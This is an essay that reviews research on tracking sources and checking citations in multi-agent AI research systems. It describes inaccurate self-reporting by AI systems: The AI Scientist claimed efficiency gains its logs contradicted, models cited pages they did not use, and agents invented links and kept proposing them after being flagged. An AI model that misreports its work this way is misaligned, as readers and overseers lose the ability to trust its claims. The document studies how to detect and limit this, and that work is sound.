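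A witness in a database also justifies the row, because the query defines what belongs in the result. But a note can lead a model to write a sentence that the note doesn't support, so finding out which input influenced the sentence doesn't show whether the sentence has support. For model-written text, a developer has to either record the link to its source when an agent makes the claim, or search for support afterwards, as VeriTrail does, and accept an estimate.

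GraphRAGProv recovers some of the exact source tracking that a database provides. A model reads the documents once and turns them into facts with three parts, such as (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese), each with a quotation. A model then translates the user's question into a database query, and ordinary software runs it and computes exactly which facts the answer came from. This works well for nationalities, but a hedged finding fits less easily into three parts, and the model could drop "may" when it extracts the fact. The software would then correctly trace the answer to a fact that overstates the finding, though someone could notice the error by checking the quotation.

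### What PROV and PROV-AGENT record

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the three main parts of the PROV web standard. An entity is a thing, such as a page or a note. An activity uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In the wheat case, a reading step used the page of trial [1] and generated note A, which belongs to agent 1.

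PROV can also state that one entity derives from another, with special types for quotations, revisions and primary sources. The primary-source type suits note C because it can link the magazine article to the trial behind it. But the standard doesn't specify when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, yet the painting doesn't derive from that paint. For an aggregator that read thirty notes, most of the effort goes into deciding which notes each claim derives from.

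*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It records each model call, with its prompt, response and settings, and links the call to the tool that used it and the data that went in and out. A developer marks each tool with one line of Python and puts a wrapper around the model, and the software captures the rest.

Souza and colleagues' test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, GPT-4o chooses among control options that a physics model has scored. Each choice influences the next layer, so the effects of one bad decision can spread through the part. With the stored graph, an engineer can fetch the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, trace it back to the sensor data, and list the later layers it affected. The researchers demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the real one, and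 the live connection was still in development. They call the evaluation preliminary and don't measure how often a trace leads to the true cause.

Such a graph would show the farmer's developer everything agent 2 received before it wrote note B. If agent 2 had opened no pages, the gap would be obvious. If it had opened two pages that don't mention later seasons, the graph would still link note B to both, using the same kind of link that connects note A to the trial. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore distinguishes sources that an agent has merely cited from sources that someone or something has judged to support the claim.

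### What a claim-evidence graph adds

Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph in which the links carry that judgment. It has three sorts of node:

- a source, with its address, an excerpt and a time stamp
- a reasoning step, with the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it
- a claim, with its wording and its place in the answer

Each link's type is "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" link also carries the entailment score from the audit measures. In the wheat graph, a strong "supports" link would lead from trial [1] to the 4% claim, and a "contradicts" link would lead from the sandy-soil test to the same claim. The claim of lasting gains would have no incoming link. A program can list all claims without incoming links in one query and could hold them back before the aggregator starts.

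Links also have a direction, because a trial can establish a claim but not the other way around. The similarity scores that search tools use have no direction.

Rasheed and colleagues don't define "refines" or "prerequisite", so two developers could use them differently. Their graph doesn't allow links into a source node, so it can't show, as PROV can, that the magazine relied on the trial. A reasoning step is a model's own account of its inference, which may not match how it arrived at the claim. I would therefore treat the passage and the supporting link as evidence, and the reasoning step as a comment that might help.

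### Who holds the record

A developer must either have each model copy the whole record into its output or have ordinary software keep the record while the models pass on only its ID.

Having each model copy the record into its output is easy to set up because the record is just more text in the prompt, and every model sees the support status. But a model can drop a field or change a quotation each time it copies the record. If software stores the record instead, a model writes "[A]" after a sentence and a program looks up the rest, so the passage and status can't change as the claim passes between models.

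*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a system that keeps the evidence in a file outside the model's context, where each fact has a link to its paper and a label of support, refute or neutral. The agent reads and adds facts by writing short programs, so the stored facts don't get paraphrased as the work goes on. However, the model still extracts the facts and assigns the labels, and any errors it makes in doing so are stored too.

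A program can catch an ID that doesn't exist or a sentence that has none, but not a valid ID on the wrong sentence. If the aggregator writes "gains last for years [A]", the lookup will return a real trial even if that trial doesn't support the sentence. The aggregator also can't see the status from a bare ID, so the software should print the status and passage next to each claim in the prompt, for the aggregator to read but not copy back.

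When the aggregator combines A and C into one sentence, it creates a new claim. That claim needs a new record that lists A and C as its parents, and someone has to judge again how well it is supported.

### A test with five agents in a row

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested the copying design. Its claims came from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 statements for checking against Wikipedia. Cao and Dou used only statements with too little evidence to confirm or refute them. They don't state how many they used, but the percentages are consistent with 500 claims and three runs each.

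Cao and Dou passed each claim through five model calls in a row. Every call began with a fresh context and the same task, to write a "concise verified summary" for the next agent, and no stage received new evidence. In the text-only version, each agent read the previous agent's text and returned plain text. In the other version, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and returned these fields as structured data (JSON). The models were Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Five chains each used one model throughout, and a sixth used all five in that order.

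To compare an output with the original claim, they used a small entailment model in both directions. If each text entails the other, the two are equivalent. If only the output entails the claim, the output has expanded it, and if only the claim entails the output, the output has contracted it. A check for contradiction comes first, and a claim that passes none of these tests counts as lost. They also split each output *C_i* into factual units and calculated

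unsupported detail = (units in C_i that neither the claim nor the evidence entails) / (units in C_i)

The results after the fifth agent were:

| Measure | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
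| Lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Record intact at this stage | – | 91.5% | – | 99.9% |

These differences are very large. Without the record, fewer than a third of the claims kept their meaning through the mixed chain, and well over half of the final content was unsupported additions. Much of the damage came at the fourth stage, where Mistral took over and the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. Because the order of the models was fixed, the drop could be due to Mistral, its position in the chain or the text it received.

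### Why the record worked so well

In the single-model chains, 74.7% of the claims were still equivalent after the first agent with text only, compared with 98.1% with the record. About two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before any agent had read another agent's output. In the mixed chain, the gap appeared later because Qwen changed little at the first stage.

The models with the record may have just copied the claim. In the mixed chain, every output of the first three agents was equivalent to the original, and a separate measure of distance in meaning was 0.000 at each of those stages, so the outputs were probably close to word for word. A model can fill in a field for the claim text by copying the claim, but if it has to write a verified summary of one short statement, it has little to summarise and may start to add things.

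The record and the output format changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Cao and Dou leave the contribution of each component to later work. A developer could test the format alone by running the same chain with JSON that contains only the claim text. If the wording stayed as stable, the status, source and history would not have helped stabilize it, though they would still be useful to readers.

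Copying works well for the agents in the middle, whose job is to pass a claim on undamaged. An aggregator can't just copy, because it has to combine A with C, decide what to do about D, and write prose that a farmer can read. No stage in the chain had several claims to merge. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may need less help.

The scores measure faithfulness to the original claim, whether or not it is true. If an agent in the text-only version corrected a false claim, the result counted as a contradiction. Passing along an unsupported claim unchanged also doesn't supply the missing evidence. Cao and Dou state that their framework doesn't verify claims or block them. They didn't test whether a final report would show readers which claims had no evidence, which is what the farmer needs to know about note B.

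The rates for intact records count an output as intact only if it was valid JSON and kept the support status, source, evidence and history that the agent had received. Each stage was scored separately, so Granite's 99.9% at the last stage doesn't mean it repaired the records damaged one stage earlier, where Mistral scored 64.6%. Mistral kept the meaning of 95.8% of the claims at that stage, so many of the damaged records were attached to claims whose meaning had survived.

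The share of records that survived all five stages isn't in the paper. For the single-model chains, multiplying the five rates gives

0.905 × 0.843 × 0.919 × 0.936 × 0.915 ≈ 0.60

This is only an illustration, because it assumes failures at different stages are independent. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 52%, if no record failed twice, to 84%, the rate at the weakest stage. For the mixed chain, the same reasoning gives a very narrow range, so about 64% of the records must have passed every check.

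These checks all cover fields that a program could have copied without errors. So I would keep the separate field for the claim text, which seems to stop small models from embellishing, and leave the rest of the record to software.

### Objections to keeping such records

Rasheed and colleagues argue that readers will still need source records as models improve, though some developers expect stronger models to make them unnecessary. Their reason is that a reader needs to know which sources support a claim even when the claim is right, whatever the model's size. I find this convincing, because even a perfect model can't recover a missing source from the wording alone. Their evidence that strong models still fail is weaker, since much of it concerns models from 2024. Better models may also make records more useful by attaching IDs to the right sentences more often.

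Rasheed and colleagues dispute the argument that logs are enough, citing The AI Scientist, an early program that ran experiments and wrote papers about them. Its task was to reduce the computing resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but computation also increased by 23% and running time by 18%, and the program's paper still claimed improved efficiency. The logs recorded what had run, but independent evaluators needed hours to work out how the program had got from those results to that claim.

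VeriTrail can trace a claim using a log that keeps every intermediate text and its inputs, but only after the answer exists. The aggregator needs the information about note B while it is writing the answer.

Storing the links between claims and evidence is cheap. If a record takes 200 tokens, the records for an answer with 28 claims take 5,600, less than a long web page. A developer can start with a table with IDs, which can hold the same links as a graph database. Judging whether each passage supports its claim is more expensive. Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection that graphs cost too much by citing systems in which graphs lowered costs or improved reasoning. But those graphs helped agents plan tasks and find documents, so they don't show how much it costs to maintain links between claims and evidence.

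Critics also worry that checking during the work will slow it down. Rasheed and colleagues respond that a short delay prevents much longer debugging later, and that automated checks on a graph run in milliseconds per claim, though they report no timings of their own. That speed is plausible for checking whether a claim has a link or whether a quotation is on the saved page. Judging entailment is far slower because it usually requires a call to a language model. A developer can still run the fast checks on every claim, and the link check would catch the missing source behind note B.

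## Making the aggregator write from the sources

The record for note B, which has an empty source field, helps only if it affects what the aggregator writes. That depends largely on whether the system attaches sources before, while or after writing the text. The system can also have software insert the sourced words into the text.

| Method | Procedure | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
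| Cite afterwards | the aggregator writes the text, then another model looks for pages that fit the sentences | one more pass over the report and the pages | a page that is on topic but doesn't support the sentence, or supports it but had no part in producing it |
| Cite while writing | the aggregator writes each sentence together with a source number | almost none | a real source on the wrong sentence |
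| Select first | a model copies out passages, groups them, and writes each sentence from one group | several model calls, up to one per sentence | details from outside the selected passages |
| Insert by reference | the aggregator writes IDs where quotations or values belong, and software fills them in | structured records, and sometimes a second draft | the model's own words around a correct value |

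The sandy-soil test from note D now needs a number and a passage. Both of these are invented: [3] and "On sandy soil, treated and untreated plots gave equal yields."

### Citing after the writing

The separate citation agent in Claude's Research feature, as Anthropic described it in a June 2025 post, is an example of the first method. With this agent, the lead agent doesn't have to carry source numbers through a long draft. Anthropic also had a model grade reports on whether the cited sources matched the claims, but the post doesn't include a score for this.

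In the wheat case, the citation agent receives a finished sentence without any numbers. If it works well, it returns:

"Studies show that the additive raises wheat yields by 4% [1], with gains that last for years."

The claim of lasting gains no longer has a false citation. But an agent that only places citations can't change "Studies show" to "One trial suggests", and many readers will assume that [1] covers the whole sentence.

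Anthropic advises having subagents save their notes to files. This preserves the "may" in note A until the aggregator reads it, but note B would still have no source.

### Citing while writing

In the second method, the prompt contains numbered passages or notes, and the aggregator has to end each sentence with the numbers of those it relies on. This method is common partly because it needs only one model call. AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit work roughly this way, but Hirsch and colleagues found low citation recall in them, so the method is not enough by itself to ensure reliable citations.

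A typical result for the farmer would be:

"One trial suggests that the additive raises wheat yields by about 4% [1], and the gains last several seasons [1]."

The first citation is right. The second points to a real trial that has nothing on later seasons.

A model can write a claim from memory and then choose a citation number that matches it, so a correct citation doesn't establish that the model used that source.

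### A source that fits and the source behind the claim

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model learnt in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes it, and then cites a retrieved page that supports it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output is identical to that of a model that relied on the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider adding citations after writing unfaithful by design, because the model looks for a source only once it has written the statement.

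To see whether citing while writing does better, researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They copied a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The model shouldn't cite a passage for a claim about penguins just because "Emperor penguin" was added to the end. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

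The 57% comes from one model under one condition, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on designing trustworthy AI systems, quotes it as a figure for current systems in general. Command R+ is also a borderline example of citing while writing, because it drafts an answer without citations before producing a cited version.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

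The control made the largest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer, because the researchers had chosen them on that basis. With the planted words, it cited 79% to 90% of them, so that figure isn't evidence that the words attracted citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the rate was 11% to 20%.

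The study also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one was slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it rules out a large gain but not a small one.

Both planting tests suggest that models choose citations partly by matching words. They don't show that the claims came from memory, since Qwen may have used the Ledger article and then cited the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, because the planted words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

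A more direct test comes from Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*. It has three steps:

1. Find a value, usually a date, that occurs in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it gives the original one, it used its memory.

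By this measure, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory, with Llama 3.1 8B having the highest rate. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

The rates depend on how wrong the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. In some of the cases the test counts as memory, then, the model may have rejected an absurd date in a passage it would otherwise have used.

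Abbas and colleagues also report that programs for checking entailment couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Their explanation, which fits ordinary use well, is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. If the passage has the right date, it supports the claim wherever the claim came from, so checking for support can't reveal the claim's origin.

However, this explanation fits the paper's own figures poorly. The edited passages no longer contain the original date, so the passage cited for a claim made from memory contradicts that claim. A competent checker should have caught this, but the main checker gave the contradicted claims a higher average support score (0.329) than the claims taken from the passages (0.214). The checkers seem to have been weak, so the test gives little evidence of how well a stronger one would spot contradictions.

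The best detector that Abbas and colleagues found compares how likely the model is to produce the value with and without the passages. At most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, because it measures whether a model could produce the value from memory, and a model that could may still take the value from the passages. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the edited text for 191 of the 220 claims it could produce without any passages.

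A developer can run the substitution test on a multi-agent system without access to such probabilities. In the wheat case, the developer would change the gain from 4% to, say, 6% on the saved pages of both the trial and the magazine, then run the agents again. If the answer still gives 4%, the figure came from a model's memory. The developer has to change every copy of the figure. The first version of the test by Abbas and colleagues left passage titles unedited, and its rates were about twice as high.

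### When a fitting source is enough

A supporting source found afterwards is enough for the farmer, who only wants to know whether the additive works, as long as someone also looked for evidence against the claim.

An auditor has a different question, namely what the system based its answer on. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant whose ruling cites one paragraph of a document. It treats the citation as valid only if the ruling would change without that paragraph. For a document *d* and a claim *c*, it defines

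CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

A score near zero means that the claim would probably have appeared anyway. The score can mislead when two sources contain the same claim. If a developer removes only trial [1], the aggregator can still take the 4% from the magazine, and vice versa. Both sources then score near zero, although the figure came from them. Removing both together avoids the problem in this case, but the developer has to know which sources overlap. When Abbas and colleagues removed passages one at a time, the scores only weakly distinguished what the model remembered from what it had read.

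A claim's origin also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. If a journal retracts trial [1], a developer will want to find every claim that came from it. A search for citations of [1] would miss a claim that was taken from it but later matched to the magazine.

Whether a source was found before or after the writing also affects how it should be counted. When three agents reach the same finding through three separate trials, their agreement is evidence for it. But when a citation agent searches for pages that agree with a finished sentence, the number it finds mostly reflects how long it searched. A developer who adds citations afterwards should at least mark those sources as found after the writing and leave them out of any count of agreeing sources.

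### Selecting the passages first

The third method selects the evidence before writing each sentence. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a model copies relevant passages word for word from the documents. A program looks for each passage in its document and drops any that it can't find. The model then groups the passages that belong in the same sentence and writes the sentences in order, each from its own group, which becomes that sentence's citation.

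For the wheat question, the trial and the sandy-soil test both contain passages worth selecting. No page mentions later seasons, so the lasting gains never enter the draft:

"A trial on 40 plots suggests a gain of 4.1% [1], but a test on sandy soil found no gain [3]."

As with claim records, the model has to select passages from the source pages rather than from the agents' notes. Otherwise, note B could be used as evidence for itself. The snippet repair in AI-Q was a partial move toward this.

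Slobodkin and colleagues had people compare this method with citing while writing, using an early Gemini model for both.

| Task | Method | Fluency, 1 to 5 | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | cite while writing | 4.7 | – | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries | select first | 4.9 | – | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers | cite while writing | 4.9 | 4.7 | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
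| Answers | select first | 4.9 | 4.5 | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Checking was much faster because the cited text was shorter. In answers, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with over 2,000 when the model cited whole documents. The support scores are harder to compare, since a whole document is more likely to contain supporting text than a short passage. In the summaries, 42% of the sentences that failed had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one.

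Those details could enter because the model's input still included the documents, with the selected passages marked. A stricter design would include only the passages, but they might not make clear what "the additive" or "this region" refers to. The version that people scored was also looser than the full method, because it planned and wrote in one call and could smooth the result at the end.

The full method needs several calls and is slower. The model's input also has to include the sentences it has already written. When the researchers left these out, about 30% of the new sentences connected less well with the preceding text.

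The selection step needs the most checking because later steps can't restore a passage it leaves out. If the model doesn't select the passage from [3], the answer will omit the sandy soil, even though it will be fluent and have a citation for every sentence.

### Letting software insert the evidence

In the fourth method, the model decides where evidence goes but doesn't write the evidence itself. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tables of data, such as basketball statistics, and had them write a field's name wherever its value belonged. Software then filled in the values and linked each one to its field.

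With the wheat records, the aggregator might write:

"One trial reports: {passage A} A field test reports: {passage D}"

The farmer would read:

"According to one trial, 'The 40 plots suggest a gain of 4.1%.' [1] According to a field test, 'On sandy soil, treated and untreated plots gave equal yields.' [3]"

The quotations can't lose a hedge. If the aggregator requests the passage behind note B, the software has nothing to insert. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues let the software print a default such as "undefined", but a research system should reject the aggregator's sentence instead.

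On 20 basketball reports, over 99% of the references pointed to the right field. A comparison program that searched the finished text for each value and linked every match was right in only 35% to 46% of cases, because the same number can be a player's points in one sentence and another player's minutes in the next. A model that reads the context would surely do better than this crude way of citing afterwards, but the result shows how easily a value can match a source it didn't come from. In a separate study, the links cut human readers' average checking time by 20%.

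The method also has drawbacks. In some settings, up to 4% of the texts contained a reference that the software couldn't fill in. Basketball reports generated with the method shared somewhat less wording with human-written reports than those generated without it. Having GPT-4 write normal prose first and then convert it narrowed this gap, but this takes about twice as many tokens. It also makes the method more like citing afterwards, since the model writes the prose before adding the references.

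Web pages aren't trustworthy tables, so in a research system a model has to fill in the fields first, and any mistake it makes there reaches the reader. The words around an inserted value are also unchecked. In "The additive reliably raises yields by {gain}", the figure could be correct while "reliably" is unsupported.

Whole quotations avoid most of these problems, but a report made up of them reads like a list of extracts. A reasonable compromise is to select passages first, have software insert the figures and any disputed wording, and have the model write the rest from those passages.

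### Conclusions that no single source states

A good report also draws conclusions that no single source states. For example, someone who reads [1] and [3] together might conclude that the additive's effect depends on the soil. If the system deletes every sentence that lacks a passage of its own, the farmer loses what may be the most useful idea in the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues scored fluency, helpfulness and support, but did not measure how many such conclusions were kept. The small drop in helpfulness, from 4.7 to 4.5, might be due to losing such conclusions or to chance.

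Each method handles the soil conclusion differently. A citation agent will find no page for it and may attach [3], which is about soil. An aggregator that cites while writing will probably put [1][3] after it, and the reader can't tell whether each source supports the claim on its own or only the two combined do. An aggregator that selects passages first can draw the conclusion only if its planning step groups both passages together. Software has no field to insert for the conclusion.

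How to cite and label a sentence depends on how much the aggregator adds. When a sentence only joins findings, such as "one trial found a gain and another test found none", each half can keep its own citation, and the sentence needs no special label.

Calculations are almost as safe if software does them. In one example from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, the model wrote an instruction to add two values from a table, and the result kept its links to both, so a reader can check the inputs and the sum separately. Software could still do a calculation that means very little, such as averaging a gain of 4.1% with a gain of zero from a different kind of test.

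The soil conclusion adds an interpretation, and it rests on an assumption that neither passage contains, namely that the trial's 40 plots were not sandy. Besides the IDs of both findings, its record should contain the status "inferred" and the assumption written out. In the answer, it could read:

"Inference from [1] and [3]: the gain may depend on the soil. The trial doesn't report its soil type."

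To check such a sentence, a judge has to read the sources together, as Hirsch and colleagues do when they pool all the passages behind a sentence. Pooling can hide sources that add nothing, so it helps to repeat the check with each source left out in turn. If the conclusion is just as well supported without [3], [3] isn't one of its premises and shouldn't be presented as one. If both sources together don't support the conclusion, the missing piece is either an assumption that the aggregator should state or a claim from its memory, which should be labeled "no source" like note B.

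A developer can also put inferences in a separate step. The aggregator first writes the sourced sentences, and a second call may then draw conclusions from those sentences alone, naming the ones it used. This keeps interpretation out of sentences that look like plain reports of a source. The sourced sentences need checking before the second call, because any errors in them will carry over into the conclusions.

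## Checking the draft and withholding what lacks support

Even an aggregator that writes from selected passages will sometimes claim more than they establish. The measurements described earlier can reveal this, but only after the answer has gone out, when the farmer may already have bought the additive. A system can run a similar check before it publishes:

1. Freeze the evidence. Software stores the pages that the agents opened and the claim records, each with a fixed ID.
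2. Check every claim in the draft against the frozen pages.
3. Return each failed claim to the aggregator with the reason, or search for better evidence.
4. Check the new version, and stop after a set number of attempts.
5. Publish the answer, publish it with labels on its weak claims, or report that the evidence supports no answer.

Freezing the evidence prevents a failed claim from passing on the second attempt just because an agent has since written another note that repeats it. If the system searches again, software should store the new pages as a new version of the evidence and recheck the claims they affect, since a page that supports one claim can contradict another. The check compares claims directly with the source pages, so it doesn't need to trace them back through the notes, as VeriTrail does.

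The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, has sensible rules for the second step. The model gives one verdict on whether the original citation supports the claim and another on whether any of the evidence does. Sources found later can't improve the first verdict. For example, if a new search finds a ten-year trial that confirms the lasting gains, the claim now has support, but [1] and [2] are still the wrong citations for it. A page that supports only one part of a claim counts as partial support, and a page that failed to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

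The check also has to cover every claim, including uncited ones, which many of the tests described earlier skip. In *DEER* (2025), another benchmark, a model finds the earlier sentences that an uncited sentence depends on and checks the uncited sentence against their sources. Claims can also get lost when a program splits the draft into separate claims. The claim checker in *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. But the annotators saw only the claims that the program had split out, so the test couldn't count any that the program had dropped.

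### Checking that the cited page exists

The easiest check is whether a link opens. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and research agents had given on DeepResearch Bench. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't open. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none. Invented links made up 3% to 13% of the total, though some may be real pages that the archive never saved.

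A saved copy of the page is enough to repair a stale link. An invented link is more serious, because the model made up the address and the claim beside it may have no source. The rates varied widely between products, all of which are now old. For OpenAI's research agent, 3.5% of links were invented and 6.6% were stale, while for the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3% were invented.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker, urlhealth, to use while answering 435 expert-written questions from the ExpertQA collection. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's detailed breakdown lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead or probably invented, but that is a share of all the links the model proposed, which may include some it later replaced.

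The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to working sites, so a system shouldn't delete a citation just because the checker couldn't open it. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links after the checker had flagged them, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. Software should therefore remove flagged links instead of relying on the model to do it.

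A developer can prevent most invented links by accepting only links that appear on the program's own list of pages the agents opened, much as Rao and colleagues suggest. But a link check shows only that a page exists. If a model replaces an invented link with a real page on the same topic, the claim passes the check and looks better supported. The study didn't measure whether the new pages supported the claims.

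Searching the page for a claim's figures takes almost as little computation, but it misses most figures attached to the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only looked for the value in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. A stricter program, which also compared the surrounding words, was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the numbers. Human annotators could trace most of the others, so a number that fails such a check is unverified but not necessarily false.

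### How often checkers are wrong

Suppose 20 of a draft's 100 sentences are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the supported sentences, so it flags 16 unsupported sentences and 8 supported ones. If the system deletes all 24, 76 sentences remain, 4 of them unsupported. The unsupported share drops from 20% to about 5%, but a third of the deleted sentences were supported. The same checker would now give the draft a perfect score, because it has already passed every remaining sentence.

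Real checkers tend to do worse than the one in the example, which would score 85% on balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags. The standard test, LLM-AggreFact, uses this measure on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. In November 2026, the best published averages were about 79.5%, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which describes a system that combines the verdicts of three models. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, and its lead over the next best is far too small to be meaningful.

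*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared another checker, based on Qwen2.5 32B, with human annotations. The table applies the measured error rates to the same 100-sentence draft, with counts rounded to whole sentences.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Left after deletion | Good sentences deleted |
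|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 80% | 10% | 76, of which 4 unsupported | 8 |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 77% | 18% | 71, of which 5 unsupported | 14 |
| One of its models alone, same average | 67% | 11% | 78, of which 7 unsupported | 9 |
| GauntletScore, ExpertQA only | 60% | 40% | 56, of which 8 unsupported | 32 |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | 86% | 27% | 61, of which 3 unsupported | 22 |

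The leading checkers all score about 60% on ExpertQA, where guessing would score 50%. This is a concern for research systems, whose questions and answers resemble those in the dataset. Long summaries are also hard to check. In one set of news summaries, the single model caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims and the combined system caught 33, partly because it read each summary one sentence at a time.

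Checkers do better when they have a short passage to read. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a model compared clinical claims with quotations, and both human annotators agreed with its verdict on all 30 sampled claims that it had rated fully supported. The sample is small, but it suggests that including the exact passage in a claim record helps the checker as well as the reader.

Some errors come from how a checker searches. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking for research reports, found that programs that read only search snippets often called a claim unsupported when the search had failed. General research agents made the opposite mistake and accepted pages as support when they were only on the same topic. The paper's own checker searches for the specific details that decide a claim. It was right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent.

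People also disagree with models about claims that only slightly overstate their sources. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 missed one of the 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, but flagged 12 claims that another annotator accepted. The paper attributes those 12 flags to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. A developer has to decide how strict to be before choosing a checker, because this affects how many hedges the final answer contains.

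### Deleting, softening or searching again

Deleting the claim of lasting gains is safe if it is false, but deprives the farmer of useful information if it is true. Softening it to "gains may last several seasons" hides its lack of support. Hardly any source could contradict "may", so a lenient checker will probably pass the new version. The farmer then reads "may" both for the 4% gain, which comes from a trial, and for the lasting gains, which have no source.

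A claim that overstates its source should be softened, as when the draft uses "raises" for an effect the trial only suggests. If a claim has no source, the answer should instead state what is missing, such as "The sources found don't cover later seasons."

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three repairs on 916 answers that a separate detector had flagged. The first deleted every claim that failed the check. The second tried to replace each failed claim with text from the source, and the third tried to rewrite it. If the new text also failed, the system tried a simpler repair and deleted the claim as a last resort.

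| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to have unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

One claim gave an arrest date and a possible prison term of 15 years, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it removed only the date. Replacement could go badly wrong. In one case, it turned a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere into a complaint about its menu, and the study counted the original claim as kept.

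The last column gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B. Two other judging models ranked the repairs in the same order but disagreed about the size of the effect. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to one and by 4 according to the other. Llama also flagged unsupported content in 78% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so the percentages in the table are probably too high. The system edited 83.5% of those clean answers. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

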